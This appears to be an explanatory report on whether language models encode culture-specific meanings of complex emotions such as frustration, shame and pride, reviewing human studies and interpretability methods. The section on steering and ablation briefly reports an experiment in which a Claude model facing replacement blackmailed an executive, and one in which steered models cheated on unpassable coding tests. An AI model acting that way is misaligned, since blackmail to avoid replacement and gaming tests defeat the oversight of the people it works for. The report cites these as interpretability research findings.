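# Cultural specificity in language models' representations of complex emotions

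## What it means for an emotion to be culturally specific

A large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, turns every word it processes into a long list of numbers. The lists for emotion words are partly organized by meaning, so "happy" tends to lie close to "glad" and far from "miserable". One model usually handles many languages, whose speakers do not all divide up their feelings in the same way. Researchers therefore ask whether the organization inside the model changes with the language and, if so, whether those changes match the differences between speakers. Answering this requires an account of how speakers differ, which psychologists and linguists have debated for decades.

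Bilingual dictionaries give *frustración* in Spanish, *frustration* in French and *Frustration* in German as the first translation of the English word "frustration". Soriano and Ogarkova (2025), in *The meaning of 'frustration' across languages*, compared the four words and found that the English one differs in meaning from the other three. English speakers treat frustration as a kind of anger. In the other languages, the word is further in meaning from anger and closer to disappointment, dissatisfaction and other feelings of people who can't do much about their situation.

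The most detailed evidence comes from native speakers' ratings of anger words in their own language on 95 features, such as how likely someone feeling the emotion is to speak loudly, feel weak or want to withdraw. Each word's average ratings form a profile, and similar profiles have a correlation close to 1. English "frustration" correlated at 0.75 with "angry" and 0.83 with "annoyed". Spanish *frustración* correlated at only 0.27 with *ira* and 0.42 with *rabia*, the two ordinary anger words, and German *Frustration* at only 0.14 with *Wut*. French *frustration* was in between, at 0.59 with *colère*, so a model that follows the same pattern should show a smaller gap for French than for Spanish. Speakers associated the Spanish, French and German words with a slumped posture and a lowered head, whereas they associated the English word and the typical anger words with a loud voice and a lifted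 chin.

Soriano and Ogarkova also counted the metaphors in a thousand citations per word. English speakers use almost the same metaphors for frustration as for anger (a correlation of 0.92), while those for *frustración* and *ira* have little in common. In large text collections, the nearest synonym of English "frustration" was "anger", but no anger word was among the five nearest synonyms in the other languages. The difference is one of degree, however, because in newspaper sentences the emotion word that most often accompanies "frustration" is an anger word in all four languages. Soriano and Ogarkova also warn that they describe default meanings, that the closest counterpart of the English word shifts somewhat with the method, and that the four words may mean exactly the same thing in a given sentence.

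Their explanation starts from the word's older meaning, which was that something blocks a person's goal. People in that situation tend to get angry if they think they can do something about the obstacle, and sad or afraid if they think they can't. On this account, English speakers made anger part of the word's meaning. Soriano and Ogarkova suggest that they did so because British and American culture is individualistic and assertive, but they did not test that link.

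### What the theories predict

A complex emotion is any emotion beyond the six "basic" ones (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), so frustration counts as one. Most complex emotions are social, self-conscious or mixed, such as pride, shame, guilt and nostalgia. An emotion concept is what people know about an emotion, including what causes it, how it feels and what someone feeling it is likely to do. A person can have the concept of nostalgia without feeling nostalgic. This report is about language models' concepts of emotions, whether or not the models have feelings.

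Research in this field often measures valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated or intense it is. These two measures capture a lot, but they don't capture power, the sense of being able to act on the situation. Frustration is unpleasant in all four languages, and much of the difference between them lies in power.

Paul Ekman's basic-emotion theory holds that six emotions evolved in all humans, each with its own facial expression, and that cultures add rules about when to show them. Pride and shame are not among the six, but researchers who extend the evolutionary approach to them predict that each has a mechanism shared by all humans, whatever words a culture uses for it, with local differences in what triggers it. James Russell's circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle by valence and arousal, and predicts that pride will be pleasant and shame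 unpleasant more or less everywhere. The model is much less informative about whether shame is close to guilt, because both are unpleasant and the two dimensions barely separate them.

By contrast, Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain makes each emotional episode out of bodily feeling and learned concepts. If two communities learn different concepts of shame, their members should differ in which episodes they experience as shame, and those episodes need not share a common essence. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka reaches a similar conclusion by paraphrasing emotion words with a small set of simple meanings that every language is hypothesized to have. The paraphrases of "shame" and its supposed translations differ, and Wierzbicka calls English "frustration" a "highly culture-specific concept". *Language Makes a Difference*, which applies the same method to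 Australian Aboriginal English and to Bislama, a creole of Vanuatu, objects to treating the English word "shame" as a neutral scientific label.

In *Do Our Emotions Have a Culture?*, Naudet (2026) jointly interviewed the psychologists Batja Mesquita and Jeanne Tsai, who approach culture through social life. Mesquita studies emotions as part of interactions between people, so pride should depend on how a community treats someone who stands out. Tsai's concept of "ideal affect" refers to how people want to feel. Two groups could feel equally proud after a success but differ in how much they value the feeling.

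The sides disagree less than this suggests. Russell, whose circumplex is the standard universal map of emotion, also co-authored one of the main studies arguing that shame is culture-specific. These positions are compatible because valence and arousal can be common to everyone while the categories people divide them into vary by culture.

### A comparison of 2,474 languages

The largest test of that combination, *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019), used dictionaries to find cases of colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. French *femme*, for example, means both "woman" and "wife", which are related concepts. If many languages use one word for grief and regret, their speakers probably treat the two as similar.

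The researchers collected colexifications, cases where a language uses one word for two concepts, across 2,474 spoken languages. They then drew networks in which each point is a concept and the line between two concepts gets stronger with the number of languages that colexify them. Finally, they compared the networks of different language families over 24 emotion concepts and looked for communities, which are clusters of concepts with stronger ties to each other than to the rest.

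The results partly supported both camps. The networks differed significantly between language families. Anxiety, for instance, was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages. Geographically closer families had more similar networks, which suggests that contact between peoples or shared surroundings shaped the meanings. Yet every family separated its emotions primarily by valence and bodily activation, so these broad dimensions looked universal.

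This is the closest thing to a world map of emotion meaning, and researchers now compare language models with it, though it is coarse for that purpose. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) reprints the 24 concepts. They include "proud", "shame", "regret", "envy" and "pity", but also "good", "bad", "want" and "like", which are hardly emotions. Guilt and frustration are missing. And because English, French, Spanish and German are all Indo-European, a network for the whole family cannot show the difference that Soriano and Ogarkova found. Showing that difference requires studies of single words.

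### Shame and pride

*Shame as a Culture-Specific Emotion Concept* (Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell, 2018) compared English "shame" with its best translations in Spanish (*vergüenza*) and Malayalam (*nanakedu*), a language of southern India. In the first study, 108 students read six short stories and rated how much guilt, shame and sadness the main character would feel, from 0 to 7. Three stories described embarrassing failures, such as ruining a violin recital or belching in a formal meeting, and three described moral failures, such as stealing jewellery or cheating a client. The second study gave 120 other students eleven new stories about moral failures. In the third, 117 students read no stories and instead rated how similar shame and guilt are, from 1 (very similar) to 7 (not at all similar).

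| | English *shame* | Spanish *vergüenza* | Malayalam *nanakedu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for embarrassing failures (study 1) | 5.32 | 5.52 | 4.12 |
| Rating for moral failures (study 1) | 4.92 | 2.46 | 1.19 |
| Correlation with the guilt word (study 2) | 0.60 | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| Dissimilarity to guilt (study 3) | 1.72 | 3.26 | 3.33 |

English, Spanish and Malayalam speakers all used their guilt words for the moral stories, so those words seem to be fair translations of one another. The shame words do not seem to match in the same way, because English speakers expect a thief to feel shame as well as guilt, while Spanish and Malayalam speakers mostly expect only guilt.

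In the first study's stories, all three embarrassing failures happen in front of an audience, while the theft and the cheating apparently go unnoticed, so *vergüenza* might depend more on being seen than on whether the failure is moral. It would still differ from English "shame", but in another way. The third study avoids this problem because it has no stories. As a control, it also compared sadness with other emotions, and those ratings hardly differed between the three languages. Its participants were all students, from one university or college per language. They had no word for embarrassment to choose, and including one might have changed the pattern.

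Kollareth and colleagues read the results as evidence against the "single emotion" account, in which each language has its own name for the same state. They prefer a prototype account, in which an emotion word covers a loose group of states, some of them better examples than others, and the group can include different states in different languages.

The universalist reply rests on a different kind of measurement. *Cross cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* reports an experiment with 899 people in 15 small-scale communities. The shame that people expected to feel over an act correlated closely with how much less others in their community would think of someone who did it (0.84 on average). Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017) ran a similar study of pride in 16 countries, reported in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*. One group rated how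 positively they would view a person in each of 25 situations, such as having many unique skills, and another group rated how proud they would feel in that situation. The average correlation within countries was 0.82, and pride in one country also correlated with the valuations of people in other countries, at 0.75. Sznycer and colleagues think that where cultures differ in pride, it is mostly because audiences value different things.

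These impressive numbers show that people are proud of what others admire, but not that the words for pride are close in meaning to the same other words in every language, or that shame blends into guilt everywhere. An emotion can have a universal mechanism even if the words for it are not equivalent across languages, and a language model learns from the words.

Even the words for pride vary less across cultures than one might expect. Van Osch, Breugelmans and colleagues (2013), in *The meaning of pride across cultures*, described pride as a prime candidate for cultural differences but found only limited variation, more in how people express it than in how they experience it. Soares da Silva (2020), in *Exploring the cultural conceptualization of emotions across national language varieties*, adds that the comparison covered 23 countries and that, surprisingly, Eastern samples associated pride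 with showing off more than Western samples did. Both Soares da Silva and Ries and colleagues also cite this work for the claim that Asian speakers see pride less positively than Western speakers. That may well be among its results, but the claim is stronger than what appears in the original summary, and a model that reproduced a sharp East–West split in pride would go beyond what that summary supports.

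Translation complicates the matter further, because a researcher who compares "pride" across languages has to pick a word in each, and that choice can itself produce a difference. Psychologists distinguish "authentic" pride in an achievement from "hubristic" pride, which is closer to arrogance. *Cross cultural evidence for the two facet structure of pride* reports both kinds in mainland China, South Korea and the United States, but languages differ in which words cover them. Portuguese *orgulho* can mean either, while *vaidade* is closer to vanity. Mandarin has one common word that translates as "proud" or "arrogant" depending on the sentence.

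### Three things that can vary

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three kinds of difference. One is a difference in what the word means, as with frustration and shame, where words that dictionaries list as translations of each other name concepts closely related to different emotions.

Cultures can also differ in what triggers an emotion, even if their members might agree on what it feels like. In *Naming Feeling*, Ogarkova, Soriano and Lehr gave speakers of five European languages the same situations to label. As Soares da Silva summarises the results, Russian speakers reported more pride at the success of a national team, and French, German and English speakers more at personal success. In another study he reviews, Northern Italians typically feel *orgoglio* (pride) about what they have done themselves, whereas Southern Italians can also feel it about what their relatives have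 done.

The last kind of difference is whether a community welcomes the emotion and allows people to show it. In *On the context dependence of emotion displays*, van Osch, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans used archival data from Olympic and national championships and found that Chinese gold medalists seemed to express less pride than American ones after beating competitors from their own group. Mesquita, who grew up in the Netherlands, told Naudet that the constant praise in the United States made her uncomfortable. In the Netherlands, nobody is supposed to be more special than anybody else, so praise leads to embarrassment.

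A language model could show one of these three kinds of specificity without the others. It might place "pride" in the same spot in every language and still predict different triggers for a Russian and an English character. Or it might place the Mandarin word for "pride" close to "ashamed" because Chinese writers often mention the two together when discussing modesty, even though the word means the same thing. Distances between words reflect all three kinds without separating them.

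### When a pattern counts as cultural knowledge

Suppose, then, that a model's numbers for an emotion word differ between two languages. That alone is weak evidence, because almost any two languages will differ somewhere. Four tests make the claim that the model has picked up something about culture much harder to satisfy by accident:

1. **It matches an independent human difference.** Somebody has to have measured the difference in people, without using the model, and the model's difference has to run in the same direction. Ries and colleagues could make such a comparison for frustration because Soriano and Ogarkova had already done the human work. For most emotion words in most languages nobody has, and a researcher who first sees the model's pattern and then looks for a cultural story will usually find one.

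2. **It survives a change of method.** The human finding on frustration held up, with some wobble, across ratings, metaphors and text collections. A pattern in a model should likewise survive other example sentences, another reasonable translation and another way of measuring similarity. If "pride" changes neighbours when a different Mandarin word stands in for it, the translation did the work.

3. **It follows culture and not merely language.** The two usually travel together, so the informative cases are those where they separate. Soares da Silva examined 488 uses of *orgulho* and *vaidade* in blogs and found that Brazilian writers leaned towards self-centred pride and Portuguese writers towards pride directed at others. The sample is small, but the language is the same and the cultures are not. A model with one fixed pattern for "Portuguese" would miss the difference.

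4. **The model uses it.** Numbers inside a model can carry information that has no effect on what the model writes. If the Spanish pattern for frustration matters, changing it should change how the model continues a Spanish story about a frustrated person, or what advice it gives to one.

A pattern can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it matched the human data and held up under new methods but never affected the model's output, it would show that the training text carries traces of culture, but not that a user in Madrid gets a reply that fits what *frustración* means there.

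Researchers hold four broad views. The first is that a model has one emotion space for all languages, organised largely by valence and arousal, with only minor differences between languages. The second is that the arrangement of emotions differs between languages in ways that match differences between their speakers, as one would expect from the human studies of frustration. The third is that the model represents emotions in other languages largely through English, so that *vergüenza* takes on the moral connotations of "shame". The fourth is that most of the reported differences are artefacts of the data, the translations or the method.

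## How emotion representations are read out of a model and compared

The four views differ on what the numbers inside a model look like, so choosing between them requires a way to read those numbers. A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the layer updates with information from earlier tokens. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per hidden state, so a 100-token story produces about 21 million numbers.

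Early layers mostly reflect the words themselves, and later layers reflect more of the context. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) shows this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts in which a user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. Only the dose changes, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At the digit that changes, the early layers show no clear difference, but in later layers the pattern associated with "terrified" is stronger for the higher dose. Fairly late layers are therefore more useful for studying how a model represents a situation and not just a word.

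### Computing an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues found such patterns as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, among them "proud", "ashamed", "guilty", "frustrated" and "nostalgic", and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude wrote 12 short stories for every combination, 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the character's behaviour, thoughts and bodily sensations had to convey the emotion.
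2. They ran the stories back through Claude, recorded the hidden states, and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion.
4. They subtracted a baseline, the average over all 171 emotions. What remains for "proud" is the way stories about proud people differ from emotional stories in general.
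5. They removed variation that has nothing to do with emotion. To find it, they ran emotionally neutral dialogues through Claude and computed the principal components, which are the directions in which the hidden states vary most. They took enough of these to cover half of the variation and removed them from every vector.

This produces one emotion vector per word, and each vector depends on the whole word list because of the baseline. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses much the same method with only the six basic emotions, so its "anger" vector represents anger relative to an average of six emotions, most of them unpleasant. If a Spanish word list had more words for shame than an English one, the Spanish baseline would shift and change every Spanish vector, even if no word differed in meaning.

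Ries and colleagues use personal narratives from sites such as Reddit and YouTube in which people describe their own state ("I feel X"). They average the hidden states at the emotion word over up to 20 passages, for 200 words in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin. Their representations therefore capture the word "frustrated" in use, whereas the Anthropic vectors capture a character who acts the way a frustrated person would. The two can differ. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the Anthropic procedure on Gemma 2 27B and then ran the vectors over ordinary documents. Even when a document contained the vector's emotion word, the strongest activation fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The word-based method is more direct for claims about what *frustración* means, while stories are more useful for claims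 about what makes people proud, provided that the situations are well chosen.

### Cosine similarity and outsized dimensions

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity. For two lists u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In Gemma, Hollowell measured 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared", and 0.930 between "compassionate" and "kind". A high value means that the model represents two emotions in a similar way, which may be because the emotions are alike or because the texts have something else in common.

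Cosine similarity can also be high just because two hidden states share one very large number. If hidden states had only three numbers, "happy" might be (180, 1, −1) and "miserable" (180, −1, 1). Their second and third numbers have opposite signs, but their cosine similarity is 0.9999 because the first number is so much larger.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this problem in four models of the time. One to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarities, especially in the later layers. In the last layer of one model, XLNet, a single dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero. When they left out the dimension that contributed most, the new similarities explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones, so different words now looked alike. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, which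 have little to do with meaning.

Timkey and van Schijndel standardise each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary by the same amount. This brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in nearly all layers. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also varied enormously. Ries and colleagues standardise in the same way. The Anthropic cleanup resembles another remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, which removes the average and the strongest principal components. It generally worked but failed in the last layers of two models. Comparing languages without such a correction risks measuring punctuation, although all four models tested are old and newer ones may have fewer or different rogue dimensions.

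### What the Anthropic study found

Sofroniew and colleagues then looked at how the 171 vectors are arranged. The strongest principal component covers about 27% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The next covers about 14% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, valence correlated with the first component at 0.81 and arousal with the second at 0.66. Claude's emotion space therefore looks roughly like Russell's circumplex.

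Sofroniew and colleagues point out that this is less impressive than it sounds, because they expected a much simpler language system to show a similar layout. Hollowell checked this in Gemma using the token representations before the first layer, where context has not yet had any effect. The valence component already correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the layers. The correlation for arousal depended much more on the later layers, rising from 0.18 to 0.67. Arousal also no longer lined up with the second component when Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone.

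The layout also does little to decide between the four views, since nearly everyone expects valence and arousal to be shared by all languages. The two components leave about 60% of the variation unexplained, and that remainder could easily include differences like the one between "frustration" and *frustración*, which is mostly about power.

Sofroniew and colleagues used English emotion words, topics and prompts, and their main text reports no test in another language. The only hints about language come from their check of which tokens each vector makes more likely. The top five for "surprised" included the Chinese character 震, which means "shake" or "shock", and the top five for "guilty" included "shame". The second result fits the English speakers in the study by Kollareth and colleagues, who treated shame and guilt as closely related. But without a comparable result in Spanish or Malayalam,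 we can't tell whether it is an English pattern or simply how Claude represents guilt.

### Comparing two emotion spaces

Researchers can use representational similarity analysis to compare a model's vectors for English words with its vectors for their Spanish translations. They measure how similar the English words are to one another, do the same for the Spanish words, and check whether pairs that are close in one language are also close in the other. Comparing each English vector directly with its Spanish translation would be risky, because Spanish text as a whole may occupy a different region of the model's space.

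Comparing emotion vectors directly can give a different result from comparing their similarity tables. In the Anthropic study, Sofroniew and colleagues computed one set of vectors for the emotions of the person speaking in a dialogue and another for the emotions of the other person. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly unrelated, but the two sets' tables of similarities between emotions were much alike.

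Here is a small example with invented numbers. Four English words have these cosine similarities:

| English (invented) | frustration | anger | disappointment | pride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frustration | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| anger | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| disappointment | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| pride | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

Their Spanish translations have these:

| Spanish (invented) | frustración | ira | decepción | orgullo |
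|---|---|---|---|---|
| frustración | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| ira | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| decepción | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| orgullo | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

Each table contains six different pairs. The English pairs average 0.35 and the Spanish pairs 0.283. To get the correlation, one subtracts these averages from the values, multiplies each English difference by its Spanish counterpart, and adds up the six products, which gives 0.165. One then divides by the square root of the two sums of squared differences multiplied together:

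correlation = 0.165 / √(0.375 × 0.188) = 0.62

The mismatch comes from frustration and anger. In English that pair is 0.45 above the average, but in Spanish it is only 0.02 above, so it contributes almost nothing to the sum. Without that pair, the correlation rises to 0.99. Leaving out any other single pair raises it to 0.70 at most.

Some studies, including Anthropic's when it compares layers, compute the cosine similarity of the two tables instead of their correlation. For these six pairs that would give 0.88, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages, so values that are positive in both tables raise it even if they don't vary together. A cosine similarity of 0.88 in one study may therefore show no better a match than a correlation of 0.62 in another. The two measures nearly agree when the similarities average about zero.

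The size of the similarity table matters even more. With 171 emotions there are 14,535 pairs, and frustration is in only 170 of them. Frustration's similarities to other emotions could differ completely between English and Spanish while the two tables still correlated at well over 0.9. A high correlation is therefore evidence that two languages share most of their structure, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a particular emotion differs, which requires looking at the individual pairs. With a very small table, chance is harder to rule out. Researchers usually test a correlation by shuffling the word labels many times and checking how often the shuffled labels produce a correlation at least as high, but four words have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries.

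The second table can also come from people, since native speakers' ratings and colexifications both give similarities between words. A model's table should count as cultural knowledge only if it matches the human table for the same language better than it matches the human tables for other languages.

### Groups, probes and features

Community detection turns a similarity table into groups. Ries and colleagues build networks like the colexification networks, but use cosine similarities as the strengths of the links, and apply the Louvain method. The method starts with every word in its own group, moves words into neighbouring groups as long as this strengthens the ties within groups relative to chance, then merges whole groups in the same way. If *frustración* is grouped with words for sadness and "frustration" with words for anger, the difference is easy to see and explain.

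The borders between groups are not fully stable, though. Hollowell sorted Gemma's 171 vectors into ten groups with a related method, k-means, and repeated this from 50 random starting points. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, the runs agreed at 0.686 on average. Anger, joy and fear kept stable cores, but "embarrassed" and "mortified" were among the emotions that switched groups most readily. Both are complex emotions close to shame, where researchers would want to look for cultural differences. If a Spanish word for embarrassment falls in a different group from its English translation, researchers should check how often the English word changes groups between two runs on the same data before interpreting the difference.

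A probe tests whether hidden states contain a given piece of information. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to predict, say, the valence of a word. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the information is there in a simple form. The model may still not use that information, and the probe may have learned something else that correlates with the label. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish 15 hidden or expressed emotions in dialogues. It was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest signal had little recognisable emotional content, so they suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

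Probe accuracy also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained probes to recognise the six basic emotions from the hidden states of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On Twitter posts, accuracy in the later layers was about 54% with no instruction in the prompt and about 80% with an instruction to identify the emotion. When they made the instruction longer without changing its purpose, accuracy fell to about 55%. A translated instruction is rarely the same length as the original, so an accuracy gap of this size between English and Spanish could come from the prompt alone.

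Minimum description length (MDL) probes measure both whether a model's hidden states contain information and how easily a probe can extract it. Suppose a sender has valence labels for 1,000 texts, half pleasant and half unpleasant, and a receiver has only the hidden states. Sending the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. If a probe trained on the first few labels can predict most of the rest, the sender only has to correct its mistakes, and the total might fall to 250 bits. If the probe needs 800 examples before it works, the total might be 850. Both probes could end up equally accurate, but the first representation makes valence much easier to extract. Ries and colleagues use this method for valence and arousal because ordinary probes can succeed by memorising. A worse score in one language could still result from how the model splits its words into tokens, or how little of the language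 it saw in training, rather than from a cultural difference.

Unlike these probes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct hidden states from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) examined 16,384 features at one layer of a model, using texts about eight emotions, and found 310 that were strongly active on emotional text and almost inactive on neutral text. In a comparison of languages, a feature that is active for *vergüenza* and "embarrassment" but not for "shame" would be interesting, particularly if nobody had been looking for it. However, researchers name features by interpreting examples, and an SAE trained mostly on English text may have no feature for a distinction that English doesn't make.

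### Steering and ablation

The tools above only observe a model. To test whether the model uses an emotion representation, researchers can steer it, which means adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues did this to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that played an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at a strength of 5% of the average size of the hidden states, raised this to 72%. Subtracting that vector, or adding "calm" at the same strength, lowered it to 0%.

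They found a similar effect in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating was about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70% with it strongly added. In one of these tasks, a steered model cheated with no sign of desperation in its text, so a researcher who read only the output would have missed the cause.

Successful steering shows that the model's output depends on that direction, but not that the direction represents only one emotion or has as large an effect without steering. Adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both made blackmail less common, so valence alone can't explain the effect. Tests of English vectors in English scenarios provide no evidence about other languages. To test for cultural knowledge, a researcher could add the vectors for "frustration" and *frustración*, in turn, while the model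 continues the same unfinished story, and check whether the character shouts more often with the English vector and gives up more often with the Spanish one.

Ablation removes something from a model's representations and checks what changes. Timkey and van Schijndel fixed single dimensions at zero and measured how much the models' word predictions shifted. In XLNet and GPT-2, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity made very little difference to the predictions, so a large value is not necessarily an important one. If removing an emotion vector changes the output, the model was relying on it, but if nothing changes, the model may have the information elsewhere. In a related experiment, Maheswaran and Desarkar replaced hidden states with those from a different text, and the predicted emotion changed reliably only when they did so at several consecutive layers.

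### What an average can hide

Nearly everything in this section starts from an average, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives a reason to distrust averaging. It notes that brain researchers have mostly failed to find a consistent signature for each emotion. A meta-analysis of brain imaging studies did not find regions that respond consistently and specifically to particular emotions, and later work suggests that the brain patterns accompanying fear, for example, vary between people and occasions. In Goldenberg and Gross's view, this is because people assemble an emotion anew each time from their interpretation of the situation. If so, a model with one consistent vector for fear would lack something central to human emotion.

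Goldenberg and Gross argue against Anthropic's claim that Claude has "functional emotions", and they don't discuss culture. But their point is also a serious problem for the study of culture, because cultural differences often depend on the situation. "Shame" and *vergüenza*, for instance, differed over theft but not over embarrassing failures, and using one average for each word blurs this.

The Anthropic design makes the problem worse because it uses exactly 12 stories for each emotion on each topic. A Spanish version would need 12 stories in which a student accused of plagiarism feels *vergüenza*, whether or not Spanish speakers would expect that emotion there. Equal numbers are a sensible precaution because they stop the vector for "proud" from representing graduations instead. But they also remove any difference in how often a situation goes with an emotion, which is one of the main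 ways cultures differ.

Goldenberg and Gross think that what Sofroniew and colleagues found is better described as "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts" than as emotions. That is a criticism if the question is whether Claude has emotions, but these representations are the right thing to study when asking whether a model's concept of shame differs between languages. People can have a fairly stable concept of shame even if no two episodes of it look alike in the brain.

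Some evidence also suggests that the averages are stable across collections of texts. Maheswaran and Desarkar computed emotion vectors from one collection and used them to classify another, with little loss of accuracy. I would not rely heavily on this result, though, because it covers only the six basic emotions, and shame or pride may well depend more on the situation.

That evidence is limited, but researchers don't have to average across topics. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* notes that every component of a language model can be inspected, unlike those of a brain. Researchers could use the same stories to compute 100 vectors for "ashamed", one for each topic, and then check whether the English and Spanish vectors differ for plagiarism but agree for a ruined party. With twelve stories per topic, the vectors would be noisy, so researchers would need more stories about fewer situations,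 preferably ones for which psychologists have already asked people in both languages what they would feel.

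## The case for one emotion space shared across languages

A universalist would expect most such comparisons to come out the same in every language. Jackson, Watts and colleagues found that every language family they studied separates emotions by valence and activation, so text in any language should reflect that division. Training should also favor a shared space, because a model that represents "sad" and Spanish *triste* with similar numbers can use what it learns about sad people from English text to predict Spanish text. A model with separate representations for each language would have to learn this again for each one, usually from much less text.

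Researchers call the proposed mechanism the semantic hub hypothesis, after a theory in neuroscience that one brain region ties together what people know about a thing from sight, sound and language. In a language model, the first layers would turn each language's words into a common code for meaning, the middle layers would work in that code, and the last layers would turn the result back into words. (The code may be closer to English than to other languages, which would make it less neutral than it sounds.)

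If a model uses one emotion space for all languages, emotion vectors from different languages should point in similar directions, translations should activate the same features, and a vector from one language should steer text in another. Some evidence supports each of these predictions, and Ries and colleagues also found that emotion words tend to cluster with their translations.

### Similar directions in six languages

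In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used a synthetic dataset in which the same neutral sentences are rewritten to express different emotions, with nine labels (sad, happy, fear, anger, disgust, surprise, envy, excitement and neutral). They averaged the hidden states over each sentence, subtracted the overall average, and computed the directions in which the sentences differ most. Because the rewrites differ mainly in emotion, the strongest directions should mostly represent emotion. The first four seem to correspond, in order, to valence, power or control, approach versus avoidance, and arousal. They kept only 50 directions, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B.

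They then compared this space with eight collections of text that people had written and labelled, in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French (the abstract gives the number of languages as five). For each emotion, they measured the cosine similarity between its averages in the artificial sentences and the human texts. They also fitted a linear map from the human texts to the artificial ones and measured the remaining error. Finally, they trained probes on the artificial sentences and tested them on the human texts. Each cell below gives the English result first and the average for the other languages second.

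| Model | Cosine similarity | Alignment error | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.81 / 1.81 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.88 / 0.83 | 1.90 / 1.86 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 0.90 / 0.89 | 1.03 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 1.73 / 1.69 | 0.39 / 0.45 |

Results in the other languages are about as good as in English. This is more impressive because the texts differ in more than language. The English ones include Reddit comments and news headlines, the German ones are plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the French ones are explanatory texts for children. Genre could have caused a difference between the German and English results, but it is harder to see how such different texts would give similar results by accident.

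The probe results may understate the case for a shared space. In four of the five models, accuracy on one collection of tweets was 0.11 in both English and Spanish, which is what guessing among nine equally common labels would give. The base version of Llama scored 0.55 in English and 0.50 in Spanish on the same tweets, so the low scores seem more likely to come from a processing error than from a property of Spanish. Without those tweets, the instruct version of Llama averages about 0.50 in English and 0.54 in the other languages.

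The other measures are harder to interpret. The averages include only matching emotions, so they don't show whether Spanish anger is much closer to artificial anger than to artificial joy. A few outsized dimensions may inflate the similarities. The linear map can also stretch and rotate one arrangement until it fits the other, which may remove the differences that a cultural account predicts.

Reichman and colleagues included a useful control, a set of school maths problems that should have little emotional structure. They measured "stress", which is how badly one space preserves the distances in another, where 0 is perfect. In the instruct version of Llama, stress was 0.28 for the maths problems, 0.20 for the Hindi stories, 0.29 for the German plays and 0.36 for the English headlines. By this measure, some emotional texts fit the emotion space no better than the maths problems do. Average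 distortion, a related measure that should be close to 1, separates the maths problems from the emotional texts much better. It was 29 for the maths problems but between 0.5 and 1.04 for five of the nine sets of emotional text. For the other four, Reichman and colleagues report only the share of badly distorted layers, which ranges from 40% to 71%.

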